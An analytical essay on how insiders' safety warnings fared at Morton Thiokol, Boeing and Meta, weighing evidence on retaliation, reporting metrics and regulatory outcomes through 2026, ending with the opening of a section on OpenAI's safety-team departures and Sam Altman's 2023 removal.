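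Vaughan called the underlying process the normalization of deviance. The O-rings were not supposed to suffer any damage. When they did, engineers analyzed it, found that they still had a safety margin, and approved the next flight. The shuttle came back, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and the next case of damage looked less alarming. Vaughan stresses that engineers and managers reached this view together. She writes, in a passage quoted by Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that nobody was playing "Russian roulette", because they believed the engineering. Commentators have since applied the idea to many other accidents, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

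Boisjoly and McDonald, who later became whistleblowers, had both taken part in reviewing and tracking the joint problem. In February 1985 Boisjoly took part in a review whose final chart called the condition of the joints "acceptable". In December McDonald wrote to NASA proposing that it stop tracking the O-ring problem. Mulloy testified to the Rogers Commission that he had rejected the idea, but that the staff who ran the tracking system had closed the entry by mistake. As a result, the problem did not come up as an open constraint in the review before *Challenger*'s last flight.

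Vaughan explains well why the shuttle was still flying in January 1986, but her account of the teleconference is less convincing. Nobody had come to see a launch at 29°F as normal, because nobody had tried one, and Lund said he had never before heard such objections from NASA's Marshall center. Some of the earlier conduct is also hard to call an innocent mistake, because people who had come to see the O-ring damage as normal would have had less reason to hide it. Thiokol's managers withheld the March test results for about three months. In October 1985 Marshall told Boisjoly not to let 130 outside experts know how urgent the problem was, even though he was asking for their help.

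### Testimony and reassignment

McDonald alerted the Commission to the teleconference, according to the Online Ethics Center. In *Post-Disaster Treatment*, Boisjoly says that company lawyers advised the witnesses to answer yes or no and volunteer nothing. Boisjoly, McDonald and Thompson ignored the advice, and Boisjoly gave a commissioner a packet of his memos. Charles Locke, the chief executive, later told Congress that the company had advised its employees to tell the truth. Both accounts may be accurate, since the lawyers' advice did not require witnesses to lie.

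From mid-March the company kept Boisjoly away from NASA while telling him how important he was to the redesign. Colleagues took his technical material, sometimes changed it, and presented it without him. He found out later that Garrison had ordered this. McDonald also lost his post. On May 1 Garrison accused Boisjoly of airing the company's dirty laundry. The next day Boisjoly and McDonald told the Commission about their new jobs. This visibly upset its chairman, William Rogers, and the Commission made the testimony public.

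Congress reacted within two weeks. The Congressional Record Index's *Morton Thiokol, Inc* (1986) lists a House resolution of May 14 to bar the company from NASA contracts pending an investigation of its treatment of the whistleblowers. Boisjoly credits "some very angry U. S. Senators" with restoring the two men's positions, while Multinational Monitor (1987) credits Rogers. By mid-June McDonald was running a task force that Locke said would lead the redesign, and Boisjoly had officially regained his contact with NASA.

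Locke denied any intention to punish them. He said that McDonald had spoken "candidly, but harshly" about NASA during the investigation, and that the company had wanted to avoid friction with its customer. Locke came close to admitting retaliation, because he gave McDonald's testimony as the reason for moving him. The evidence of retaliation is stronger here than it was for Gebru or Wigand, whose employers gave reasons unrelated to their warnings. Morton Thiokol also corrected itself unusually fast, about six weeks after the May 2 hearing, while the government was both investigating the company and buying its boosters.

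### The redesign and the two careers

The new joint had a third O-ring, heaters to keep the rubber warm, and a metal lip that kept the gap from opening as far. Bonded insulation replaced the putty. NASA flew the shuttle again on September 29, 1988, 32 months after the disaster and more than three years after Boisjoly's memo. His team had asked for only a handful of engineers and technicians, but it took the disaster and the grounding of the fleet to bring about these much larger changes.

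McDonald stayed with the company and retired in 2001. Boisjoly considered the reinstatement superficial and said top managers controlled the redesign that McDonald was supposed to be leading. At a private meeting in May 1986, Locke made it sound as though the two men were on probation. Some colleagues blamed them for damaging the company. Boisjoly went on sick leave in July, less than six months after the accident, and moved to long-term disability at 60% of his salary in January 1987. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility in 1988.

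The difference in rank may explain part of this. McDonald got back a visible post that outsiders could check on, and Locke had described its duties to Congress. Managers could again weaken Boisjoly's restored working relationship with NASA without changing his title. He also says that some people who had kept quiet were promoted.

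## Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed less than five months apart, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. Investigators mainly blamed the design of a piece of flight-control software. Boeing engineers had questioned that software years earlier, in emails that became public only after the crashes. Unlike the *Challenger* engineers, who had warned about the part that failed, the Boeing employees who became famous had mostly warned about other problems. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built both planes, feared that rushed work was leaving defects in the aircraft.

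### MCAS and the two crashes

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted in a different position, which changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that measure the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

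On both fatal flights, the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. When the pilots corrected this, MCAS pushed the nose down again, more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) summarizes the Indonesian investigators' nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, missing entries in the maintenance log and the crew's handling of the emergency. One investigator said the crash would not have happened if any of the nine had been absent. Ethiopia's final report also named repeated MCAS commands caused by a bad sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

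Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had obtained permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of their manual. Boeing had a financial reason to present the MAX as almost the same plane as its predecessor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* puts the possible cost at $200 million to nearly $400 million.

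### The engineers' questions about MCAS

The committee's Democratic staff wrote that report, and its language is harsh, but it quotes Boeing's emails and test results. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and the committee found no evidence that the company told the FAA.

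In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The engineer was an authorized representative, an employee whom the FAA allows to check designs on its behalf. In March 2016 the two leaders of the MAX program, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail surface further at low speed. Three months later, MCAS worked against a pilot during a test flight. An authorized representative again raised the danger of faulty sensor data, and another engineer asked whether it was a safety issue if MCAS activated repeatedly. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety," but acknowledged that a pilot who kept fighting MCAS could end up with the plane badly out of trim.

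These questions were directly relevant to what went wrong in both crashes. The authorized representatives had formal responsibility for safety, which made them senior in expertise, but they did not take their concerns to the FAA. Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. Nobody is known to have punished the engineers who asked the questions. Their colleagues answered or discounted the questions, and Boeing went ahead with the design.

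Fear may have discouraged them from pressing harder. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its authorized representatives, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

### Curtis Ewbank and the rejected safeguard

Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on the MAX's cockpit systems, wanted Boeing to add synthetic airspeed, a system that calculates the plane's speed from other data so that a computer can check the sensors' readings. The 787 Dreamliner already had a version. According to HeraldNet, managers rejected the idea twice because of its cost and its possible effect on pilot training, and Teal then rejected it for the same reasons. The House committee dates an email about the rejected request to 2013, while press accounts place Ewbank's effort in 2014.

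Ewbank had relevant expertise but no evident access to top management. AirInsight's *Insight Monday 22 June 2020* (2020) reports that he resigned in 2015 after managers dismissed his concerns, then returned in 2018. He filed an internal ethics complaint only after the second crash. Fox Business' *Boeing cut 737 Max safety system to save money* reports that he waited because he feared retaliation. His complaint is evidence about an earlier decision, but it came too late to help Boeing prevent the crashes.

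Synthetic airspeed was not directly related to MCAS, but it might have exposed the false sensor readings. According to Plant's *Reports say Boeing insider filed safety complaint about Max*, Ewbank was not sure it would have prevented the crashes, and a former senior employee thought Ewbank overestimated what it could do on a plane with fewer sensors than the 787. The rejection is still informative because managers turned down a safety feature partly to avoid extra pilot training, the same goal that had led Boeing to play down MCAS.

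The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019, after China, the European Union and Canada had acted. It let the plane fly again in November 2020, almost five years after the first email about the single sensor. By then, Boeing had changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they detected a problem. Pilots also had to train in a simulator. In December 2022, Congress required Boeing to fit the MAX with an additional, calculated check on the angle of attack, similar to what Ewbank had wanted.

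### Ed Pierson's request to halt the line

Pierson oversaw production support for final assembly at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington. He was a senior insider by position and because he could take his concerns to Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 program. His testimony to Congress, *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (2019), describes a factory falling behind in 2018 while Boeing raised output from 47 planes a month to 52. Jobs behind schedule had grown to more than ten times the normal number, planned overtime had more than doubled, and recorded quality problems had risen by over 30%. Late parts forced mechanics to work out of sequence, which made it easier to miss a step.

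On June 9, 2018, Pierson emailed Campbell that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and asked him to shut down the line until workers could finish the planes safely. Campbell replied that safety and quality came before the schedule. The two met on July 18. By Pierson's account, Campbell said he couldn't stop the line, and when Pierson pointed out that the military stopped operations over smaller problems, Campbell answered, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." Campbell promised to collect overtime figures and have engineers look for safety risks. Pierson retired voluntarily two weeks later and never learned of any such analysis.

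After the Lion Air crash, Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Boeing's 737 factory, wrote to Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, and spoke three times with Michael Luttig, the general counsel. He asked for a team of experts to review the factory's data and interview its workers. On February 14, 2019, a company lawyer told him that Boeing had found nothing in its data to suggest hidden defects. He wrote to the board five days later. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed before he got an answer.

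Boeing later said that senior executives had twice reviewed Pierson's concerns, that he had not identified a particular defect, and that his suggested link to the crashes was "completely unfounded". Boeing did hear him out, and he has not claimed that it punished him. But a factory manager who reports exhausted workers and rising error rates is describing conditions that produce defects, and he should not have to find a defective plane before the company acts. Campbell's assurance was only messaging, since the line kept running at the higher rate. Boeing finally stopped building the MAX in January 2020, because it could not deliver grounded planes.

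Boeing had a stronger case about the crashes themselves. The sensor that misled MCAS on the Lion Air flight did not come from Renton. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). Pierson points out that mechanics installed it only because the original sensor had failed on a plane a few months old. Ethiopian investigators said that "production quality defects" had probably caused the sensor to fail in the Ethiopian crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that the American and French agencies disagreed and blamed a bird strike. Poor factory work may have contributed to the crashes, but nobody has established that it did. Sensors fail for many reasons, and a safe design would have prevented one bad reading from repeatedly forcing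 the nose down.

Pierson's warning seems better supported as a warning about the factory. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Renton had opened the plug to allow rivet repairs, and that nobody had replaced its four bolts or recorded the work. Pierson had warned about out-of-sequence work in 2018, and in his testimony he listed incomplete paperwork and missed inspections among the likely results of such work.

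### John Barnett and Sam Salehpour

Two other well-known warnings concerned the 787, so neither could have prevented the MAX crashes. John Barnett was a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina until he retired in 2017. The problems he reported fell within his expertise and responsibilities, but he had no route to top management. He said that sharp metal shavings lay near wiring, that workers had fitted faulty parts to meet deadlines, and that a quarter of the emergency oxygen units in one test had failed.

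The FAA confirmed part of this. In 2017 it found that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 faulty parts, and it required the company to clear shavings from planes before delivery. Boeing said the shavings did not endanger flights and denied fitting faulty parts. It acknowledged that some oxygen bottles from a supplier had not worked properly, but said it had removed them before they reached any plane.

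Barnett alleged that managers had criticized him for putting violations in writing, given him poor reviews and blocked his transfer to other jobs. The Labor Department dismissed his retaliation complaint, and he appealed. He died in March 2024 while in Charleston to give evidence in that case, and police concluded that he had died by suicide. His family sued Boeing, which settled in 2025, so no court decided whether its treatment of him had contributed to his death.

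Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that Boeing was using too much force to join sections of the 787's fuselage and leaving gaps it should have filled. Boeing's limit was 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet of paper. Salehpour said that in the data he had examined, crews had failed to deal properly with 98.7% of the gaps above that limit. He feared the extra stress would shorten the life of the composite material and wanted the planes grounded for inspection. He also alleged that his boss had threatened him with violence and that the company had excluded him from meetings and moved him to the 777 program. Like Barnett, he had technical expertise but was not close to top management.

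Boeing replied that it had put a test airframe through 165,000 simulated flights, more than three times the number expected in a 787's life, without finding fatigue in the composite structure. It said maintenance inspections of hundreds of planes in service had found no such damage either. This is strong evidence against an immediate danger. The inspections matter more than the test, because crews may have assembled other planes differently from the test airframe. But few 787s were yet old enough to show what happens late in their lives. Boeing had halted most 787 deliveries for over a year, until August 2022, partly to correct these gaps. The FAA investigated Salehpour's claims but did not ground the fleet.

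### Speak Up and the expert panel

Boeing's internal reporting channel, Speak Up, lets employees report safety and quality concerns, anonymously if they wish. In 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. A 24-member panel spent a year interviewing staff and reading company documents, mostly before the door-plug accident. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, also covered the company's safety management system and the use of Boeing employees to act on the FAA's behalf.

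The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and other employees. Koenig (2024) reports that the people responsible for checking Boeing's planes questioned whether they could raise concerns without retaliation. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* adds that the panel attributed some of this hesitation to managers' conflicts of interest. Employees may be reluctant to report a problem if the manager who handles the report also decides their pay. Employees also doubted that reporting would change anything, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. The panel credited Boeing with reorganizing the management of its authorized representatives in a way that left fewer opportunities for retaliation.

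Boeing encouraged its staff to "Seek, Speak & Listen", but The Air Current quotes the panel as observing that the company paid little or no attention to seeking or listening. Boeing also gave the panel no quantifiable measures of whether its safety programs worked. Interviews can show that employees fear retaliation, but not how often it happens. Ewbank's delay suggests that the fear alone does damage.

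After the door-plug accident, Boeing said that Speak Up reports had risen by more than 500% compared with 2023, and presented this as progress toward a culture free of fear. The number of reports depends on how many problems employees notice and what share of them they report. A sixfold rise could mean that employees noticed six times as many problems, or that they went from reporting one problem in ten to reporting six in ten.

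Boeing's factories can hardly have become six times worse within a few months, so most of the increase probably came from greater willingness to report. But that doesn't prove that employees trusted the company more. The accident had frightened people, managers were asking for reports, and some employees may have wanted a written record in case something else went wrong. Reports from Boeing whistleblowers to the FAA also rose, from 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in 2024, which suggests that many people still preferred to report problems outside the company.

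Other figures would help show whether reports to Speak Up are rising because employees trust it more or because there are more defects. If employees trust it, more of them should sign their names, and Boeing should be able to show how many reports led to a repair or a changed procedure. Outside inspections would also help, since a rise in reports is encouraging if inspectors are finding fewer defects and worrying if they are finding more. The same problem will arise in judging AI companies' reporting channels.

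### Production, prosecution and safety culture by late 2026

In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States by deceiving the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and met certain conditions for three years. The door plug blew out two days before that period ended. The families' lawyer argues in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that the accident exposed Boeing's failure to meet its safety obligations, and prosecutors also concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal.

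Prosecutors made a new agreement with Boeing in 2025 that required no guilty plea. Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety measures. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant, Fortune (2025) reports. The judge dismissed the charge that November, despite doubting that the agreement would keep the public safe. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). A jury had acquitted the only Boeing employee prosecutors charged, a former chief technical pilot. A Delaware court has dismissed a shareholder suit that sought to hold directors and officers responsible for the problems behind the door-plug accident, according to Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*.

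There is less evidence about Boeing's safety culture. No outside body appears to have published a repeat of the expert panel's interviews, and the company's count of its own reports is no substitute for them, so it is hard to tell whether employees are less afraid than they were in 2023.

The clearest change since the door-plug accident is that the FAA now limits how fast Boeing can build the MAX. The agency capped output at 38 planes a month in early 2024 and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In May 2026 it approved 47, as Catchpole and Shepardson (2026) report in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow*. Delays in making wings have slowed Boeing's effort to reach that rate steadily, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. CAPA reports in *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* that the company's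 next goal is 52 a month in 2027.

Boeing was making the same production increase, from 47 to 52 planes a month, when Pierson asked it to stop the line. In 2018 Campbell could refuse him without consulting a regulator. Boeing now needs the FAA's agreement to raise production. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that a new 737 assembly line must also pass an FAA audit before it can start deliveries. But the agency has relaxed some of its other controls. Since September 2025 it has again let Boeing issue final safety certificates for some of its own planes.

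## Facebook and the harm its own staff measured in teenagers

Facebook's count of user reports, like Boeing's count of safety reports from employees, was hard to interpret because it depended on how willing people were to report a problem. In a 2021 survey by Instagram, which Facebook owns, about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Few users reported bad experiences to the company, and its published statistics made harmful content look rare. Arturo Béjar, who had once led Facebook's work on user safety, sent the survey's results to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and got no reply. The company renamed itself Meta later that year. It made its largest changes for teenagers after dozens of states had sued it.

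### Arturo Béjar's email

From 2009 to 2015 Béjar ran the engineering and product teams responsible for keeping Facebook's users safe. He reported to the chief technology officer and reviewed products with Zuckerberg and other executives every six months. In *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Bejar, 2023), he explains that he returned to the company in 2019 because his daughter and her friends had been getting unwanted sexual advances online since they were 14. He spent two years as a part-time consultant to Instagram's well-being team. He was a contractor when he gave his warning, but his earlier post made him a senior insider.

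Bejar found that most of his old team's tools were gone. One had let teenagers say what was wrong with a post and how it made them feel, then suggested a message to send to the person who had posted it. According to 2013 slides made public in *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023), 37% of the people who received such a message deleted the post. Nobody on the Instagram team knew about this work.

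On October 5, 2021, with weeks left on his contract, Béjar sent an email to Zuckerberg and three other executives: Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer; Chris Cox, the chief product officer; and Adam Mosseri, who ran Instagram. He wrote that 51% of Instagram users had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days. Only 1% of them reported it, and Instagram took down the content in 2% of those cases, which works out to one bad experience in 5,000.

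Béjar wanted Meta to find out what was upsetting people and how much of it broke the rules, and to build features that tell users when they have hurt someone. He did not ask for stricter rules or more moderators. He also said he might be wrong and asked for any data he had missed.

Sandberg replied with sympathy for Béjar's daughter but proposed nothing. Mosseri asked for a meeting. According to Tansa's *Uploaded and Re-Uploaded*, Béjar spoke to Mosseri and Cox, who said they were well aware of how many children had been affected. In a *Wall Street Journal* profile that afridaynews (2023) reposted, Béjar recalls that part of him had been "hoping they just didn't know". Zuckerberg did not reply, and Béjar could not remember that happening before.

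Nobody is known to have punished Béjar, and his contract was ending anyway. But in September 2023 he still could not find a way for a minor to tell Instagram that a conversation contained unwanted sexual advances.

### The Instagram survey

Instagram's researchers called their survey BEEF, for Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. Their slides, Instagram (2024), later became a court exhibit. In the summer of 2021, the researchers drew a random sample of users around the world and asked each person about five problems chosen at random from a list of 22. For each problem, people could answer that it had happened in the last seven days, earlier, or not at all. The researchers then asked anyone who reported a recent problem where it had happened and who was responsible.

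Béjar's email overstated the figures for teenagers. He wrote that 24.4% of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted advances in the past week. The researchers had given him that figure, but it covered only teenagers who had reported at least one bad experience. They later corrected it to 13% of everyone that age. The correction fits the slides, where 54.1% of that age group reported a recent problem, because 24.4% of 54.1% is about 13%.

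Among users aged 13 to 15, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys said other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves that week. More boys than girls said someone had bullied them (14.4% against 8.6%). More than 8% of the age group had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, according to court filings summarized by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against large technology companies.

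The 51% figure is harder to interpret. The 22 problems included seeing too many ads and having the app crash, so many of the "bad experiences" were merely annoying. But the researchers asked each person about only five problems, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 must have been higher. About a third of respondents also quit before giving their age, and the teenagers who finished may have differed from those who did not.

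Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, objected in the *Journal* profile that the survey was worldwide and did not define unwanted advances precisely. He was right about the wording, which could cover anything from a clumsy compliment to a demand for nude photographs, so 13% is a poor estimate of how many teenagers met a predator. It is still good evidence that a very large number of children were getting sexual attention they didn't want. Béjar had asked for research that would show how serious the problem was.

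The survey also tested Instagram's safety work by comparing ordinary users with a group that the company had kept from receiving the features its community teams built in the first half of 2021. The researchers found significant improvements in only two of the problems they compared, disturbing images and difficulty posting. Users with the features worried more about their data.

### Two measures of harm

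In public, Meta preferred to cite "prevalence", the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. For July to September 2021, it put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Instagram at 0.05% to 0.06%, or five or six views in every 10,000. That share looks negligible next to a survey in which roughly a tenth of young teenagers said they had been bullied that week.

Much of the gap arises because prevalence is a share of views, while the survey result is a share of people. Suppose a teenager looks at 300 posts a day, or 2,100 a week. If five views in 10,000 contain bullying, she will see about one bullying post a week. If those posts are scattered at random, about 65% of teenagers like her will see at least one that week. Both numbers can be correct, but a reader who sees only the prevalence figure will think hardly anyone is affected.

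The two measures also define harm differently. Prevalence counts what breaks the company's rules, but a sexual message to a child can fall within them (Ortutay, 2023). When Béjar's daughter posted about cars, a stranger told her to "get back to the kitchen", which upset her badly but did not break the rules. A private message also has only one intended viewer, so it would barely affect a count of views even if the company included it. In the survey, people who had received unwanted advances said 68.6% of those advances came through direct messages.

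Users' reports of harm are not a good basis for deleting content. Béjar's team had learned before 2015 that half of the posts behind teenagers' most intense complaints looked harmless to an outsider. One 16-year-old boy had reported as bullying a post that said, "I got contacts. No more glasses." The post may have mocked him, or he may have clicked the wrong button. A moderator could not tell which, so Béjar preferred tools that asked the teenager what was wrong.

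Prevalence is a reasonable measure of how well moderators enforce the rules, but Meta also used it to answer questions about how safe teenagers were. The choice of measure mattered inside the company too, because staff got resources and rewards for improving the numbers managers tracked. Béjar told senators that for Meta "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". Meta had surveyed users about their bad experiences, and had also been running an older survey of the same kind, called TRIPS. But it did not adopt the goal Béjar's team proposed in 2020 of reducing bad experiences as users defined them.

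### Frances Haugen's documents and Meta's reply

Béjar sent his email on the day Frances Haugen testified to the Senate. Haugen had been a product manager at Facebook, working mainly on political misinformation. She was not a senior insider and had no special authority over research on teenagers. Her evidence mattered because she had copied thousands of pages of other people's work, which the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing in September 2021.

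According to the best-known internal slide, Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Meta replied that the figure was a third of the girls who already had such problems. It also said that on eleven of twelve issues, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who were struggling more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt. The first correction is fair, and the same kind of correction cut Béjar's 24.4% to 13%. Teenagers may also be wrong about what makes them unhappy, but that objection applies less to Béjar's survey, in which respondents reported whether a particular thing had happened.

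Zuckerberg wrote to staff that the accusations made no sense, and asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would build a large research program. The program suggests that some people at Meta wanted to know what the research would find, but not that executives acted on the findings. Zuckerberg left Béjar's survey unanswered the same day he defended the company's research.

He also warned that if the public attacked companies for studying their effects on the world, the companies would learn that it was safer not to do such research.

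### The incentive to stop looking

He was right about the incentive, and Meta's critics say it shaped the company's behavior. In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, former researchers in Meta's virtual reality division, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had restricted research on children after Haugen's leak. Both had relevant expertise but were not close to top management. They and other whistleblowers gave Congress documents that they said showed lawyers advising researchers to describe findings more vaguely or to involve the legal department so that attorney-client privilege would protect the results. Sattizahn also said that managers had ordered the deletion of an interview in which a German teenager described adults propositioning his brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality.

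Meta called this a false narrative built from a few examples. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in that division since the start of 2022, and that privacy law required it to delete data collected from young children without a parent's consent. The privacy explanation is plausible for a single recording. The number of studies is a less useful response, because the whistleblowers complained about what researchers could ask and write down. Tobacco companies also kept doing research after their lawyers began to control it.

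Court filings unsealed in November 2025 describe Project Mercury, a 2020 study done before the leak, in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the project and blamed the results on negative press coverage. Meta says the method was flawed. The objection has some merit, because participants knew they had given up Facebook and may have expected to feel better, but Meta could have designed a better study if it wanted the answer.

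A lawyer might prefer that a company not study the harm its products cause, because the findings can be used against it in court. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the judge relied on internal documents as evidence of what the company knew. PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026) lists several, including a 2019 test in which 26% of the accounts that Facebook's systems recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers, and a 2022 presentation that reported signs of problematic use in 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users. Without this research, the state would have had a harder case, and Meta would have known less about how to protect children.

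Béjar's proposal would weaken that incentive. He wants regulators to make every large platform ask teenagers the same questions and publish the answers each quarter, like financial results. A company could no longer avoid evidence by not collecting it, and its rivals would have to publish equally embarrassing numbers.

### Teen Accounts

In September 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which make the accounts of users under 18 private by default and limit who can message them and what they see. This was a real change, and it addressed a problem found in the survey, where 93.8% of unwanted sexual advances came from strangers.

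A year later Béjar, academic researchers and several child-safety groups published *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, a test of Instagram's protections. They used test accounts to try 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta had announced. They judged that 30 (64%) no longer existed or did not work, nine worked with limitations, and eight worked as described.

Meta said that the report misrepresented its tools and how families used them, and that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content and had less unwanted contact. The testers were not neutral, and they counted a minor reminder the same as a block on strangers' messages, so 64% of the tools failing does not mean that teenagers had lost 64% of their protection. But anyone can repeat a test of a filter, while checking Meta's claim about unwanted contact requires the company's data.

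### The 2026 trials

Meta lost twice in court before it settled with the states. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million to a woman who said she became addicted as a child. Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that the judge let the verdict stand in June. In March, a New Mexico jury had found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

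In August the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million for treatment and prevention. He ordered Meta to hide "like" counts from minors by default, stop most notifications at night and during school, and limit minors to 90 hours a month. He refused to restrict autoplay, endless scrolling or recommendation algorithms, partly because competitors use them too and partly because he thought such orders might violate free speech law. Meta planned to appeal and said the claims against it misrepresented the facts (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*).

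Later that month, eight days into a federal trial in California, Meta settled with 47 states. It will pay between $12.1 billion and $17.1 billion, according to CyberInsider. By default, Meta will limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and block them from midnight to 6 a.m. It has six months to make the product changes, starting from the judge's approval of the deal on August 26, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The Korea Times' *Meta reaches $17 bil. settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that about 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar protections and making similar payments. DuPont had likewise wanted limits on CFCs to apply to its rivals.

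An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and report to the states, with public summaries. But JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) notes that the auditor may see only "nonprivileged" material. If Meta did route sensitive research through its lawyers, the auditor might never see it. When she approved the deal, the judge raised concerns about how Meta was handling privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

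Private lawsuits continued after the settlement. In October, Meta settled with a teenager during another trial, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026).

### What brought about the changes

The quickest change followed Haugen's leak. Instagram paused its plan for a version for children under 13 on September 27, 2021, thirteen days after the *Journal* published the research on teenage girls. State attorneys general had been asking Instagram to drop the plan since May, but the leak made it much harder to defend.

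No known product change followed directly from Béjar's email. Meta introduced Teen Accounts almost three years later, eleven months after the states sued and seven weeks after the Senate passed a child-safety bill. No court had ordered it to, and staff had been proposing protections for years, but the timing suggests that outside pressure was the deciding factor. The 2026 settlement, nearly five years after the email, resulted from the lawsuits.

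Insiders contributed a good deal to those lawsuits. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, notes that the states' investigation followed the *Journal*'s 2021 articles, which drew on Haugen's documents. Government investigators subpoenaed Béjar in 2023 to testify about his emails, which persuaded him to speak publicly. The states were able to use in court the figures that Meta's executives had been able to ignore in 2021.

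Béjar still does not have the regular public survey he asked for. The closest thing in the settlement is a new independent research foundation, to which Meta will give data from users who consent. The settlement also requires Meta to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content within six hours. That will help teenagers who report something, but if only 1% of bad experiences lead to a report, as Béjar's email said, Meta could meet the target without learning about the other 99%.

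## OpenAI and the departures of its safety staff

Most of the safety researchers who have left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were warning about AI systems that did not exist yet, whereas Arturo Béjar could give Meta's executives figures for harm that teenagers had already suffered. OpenAI had hired the researchers to think about future systems. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ten months later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team.

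### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, was one of the four directors behind the decision. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and Sutskever and two other directors lost their seats.

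Whether the board's removal of Altman was a safety warning is disputed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. OpenAI cites a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded in March 2024 that the board had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only a summary of the review. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't check the company's safety work, even if they have no objection to a particular product.

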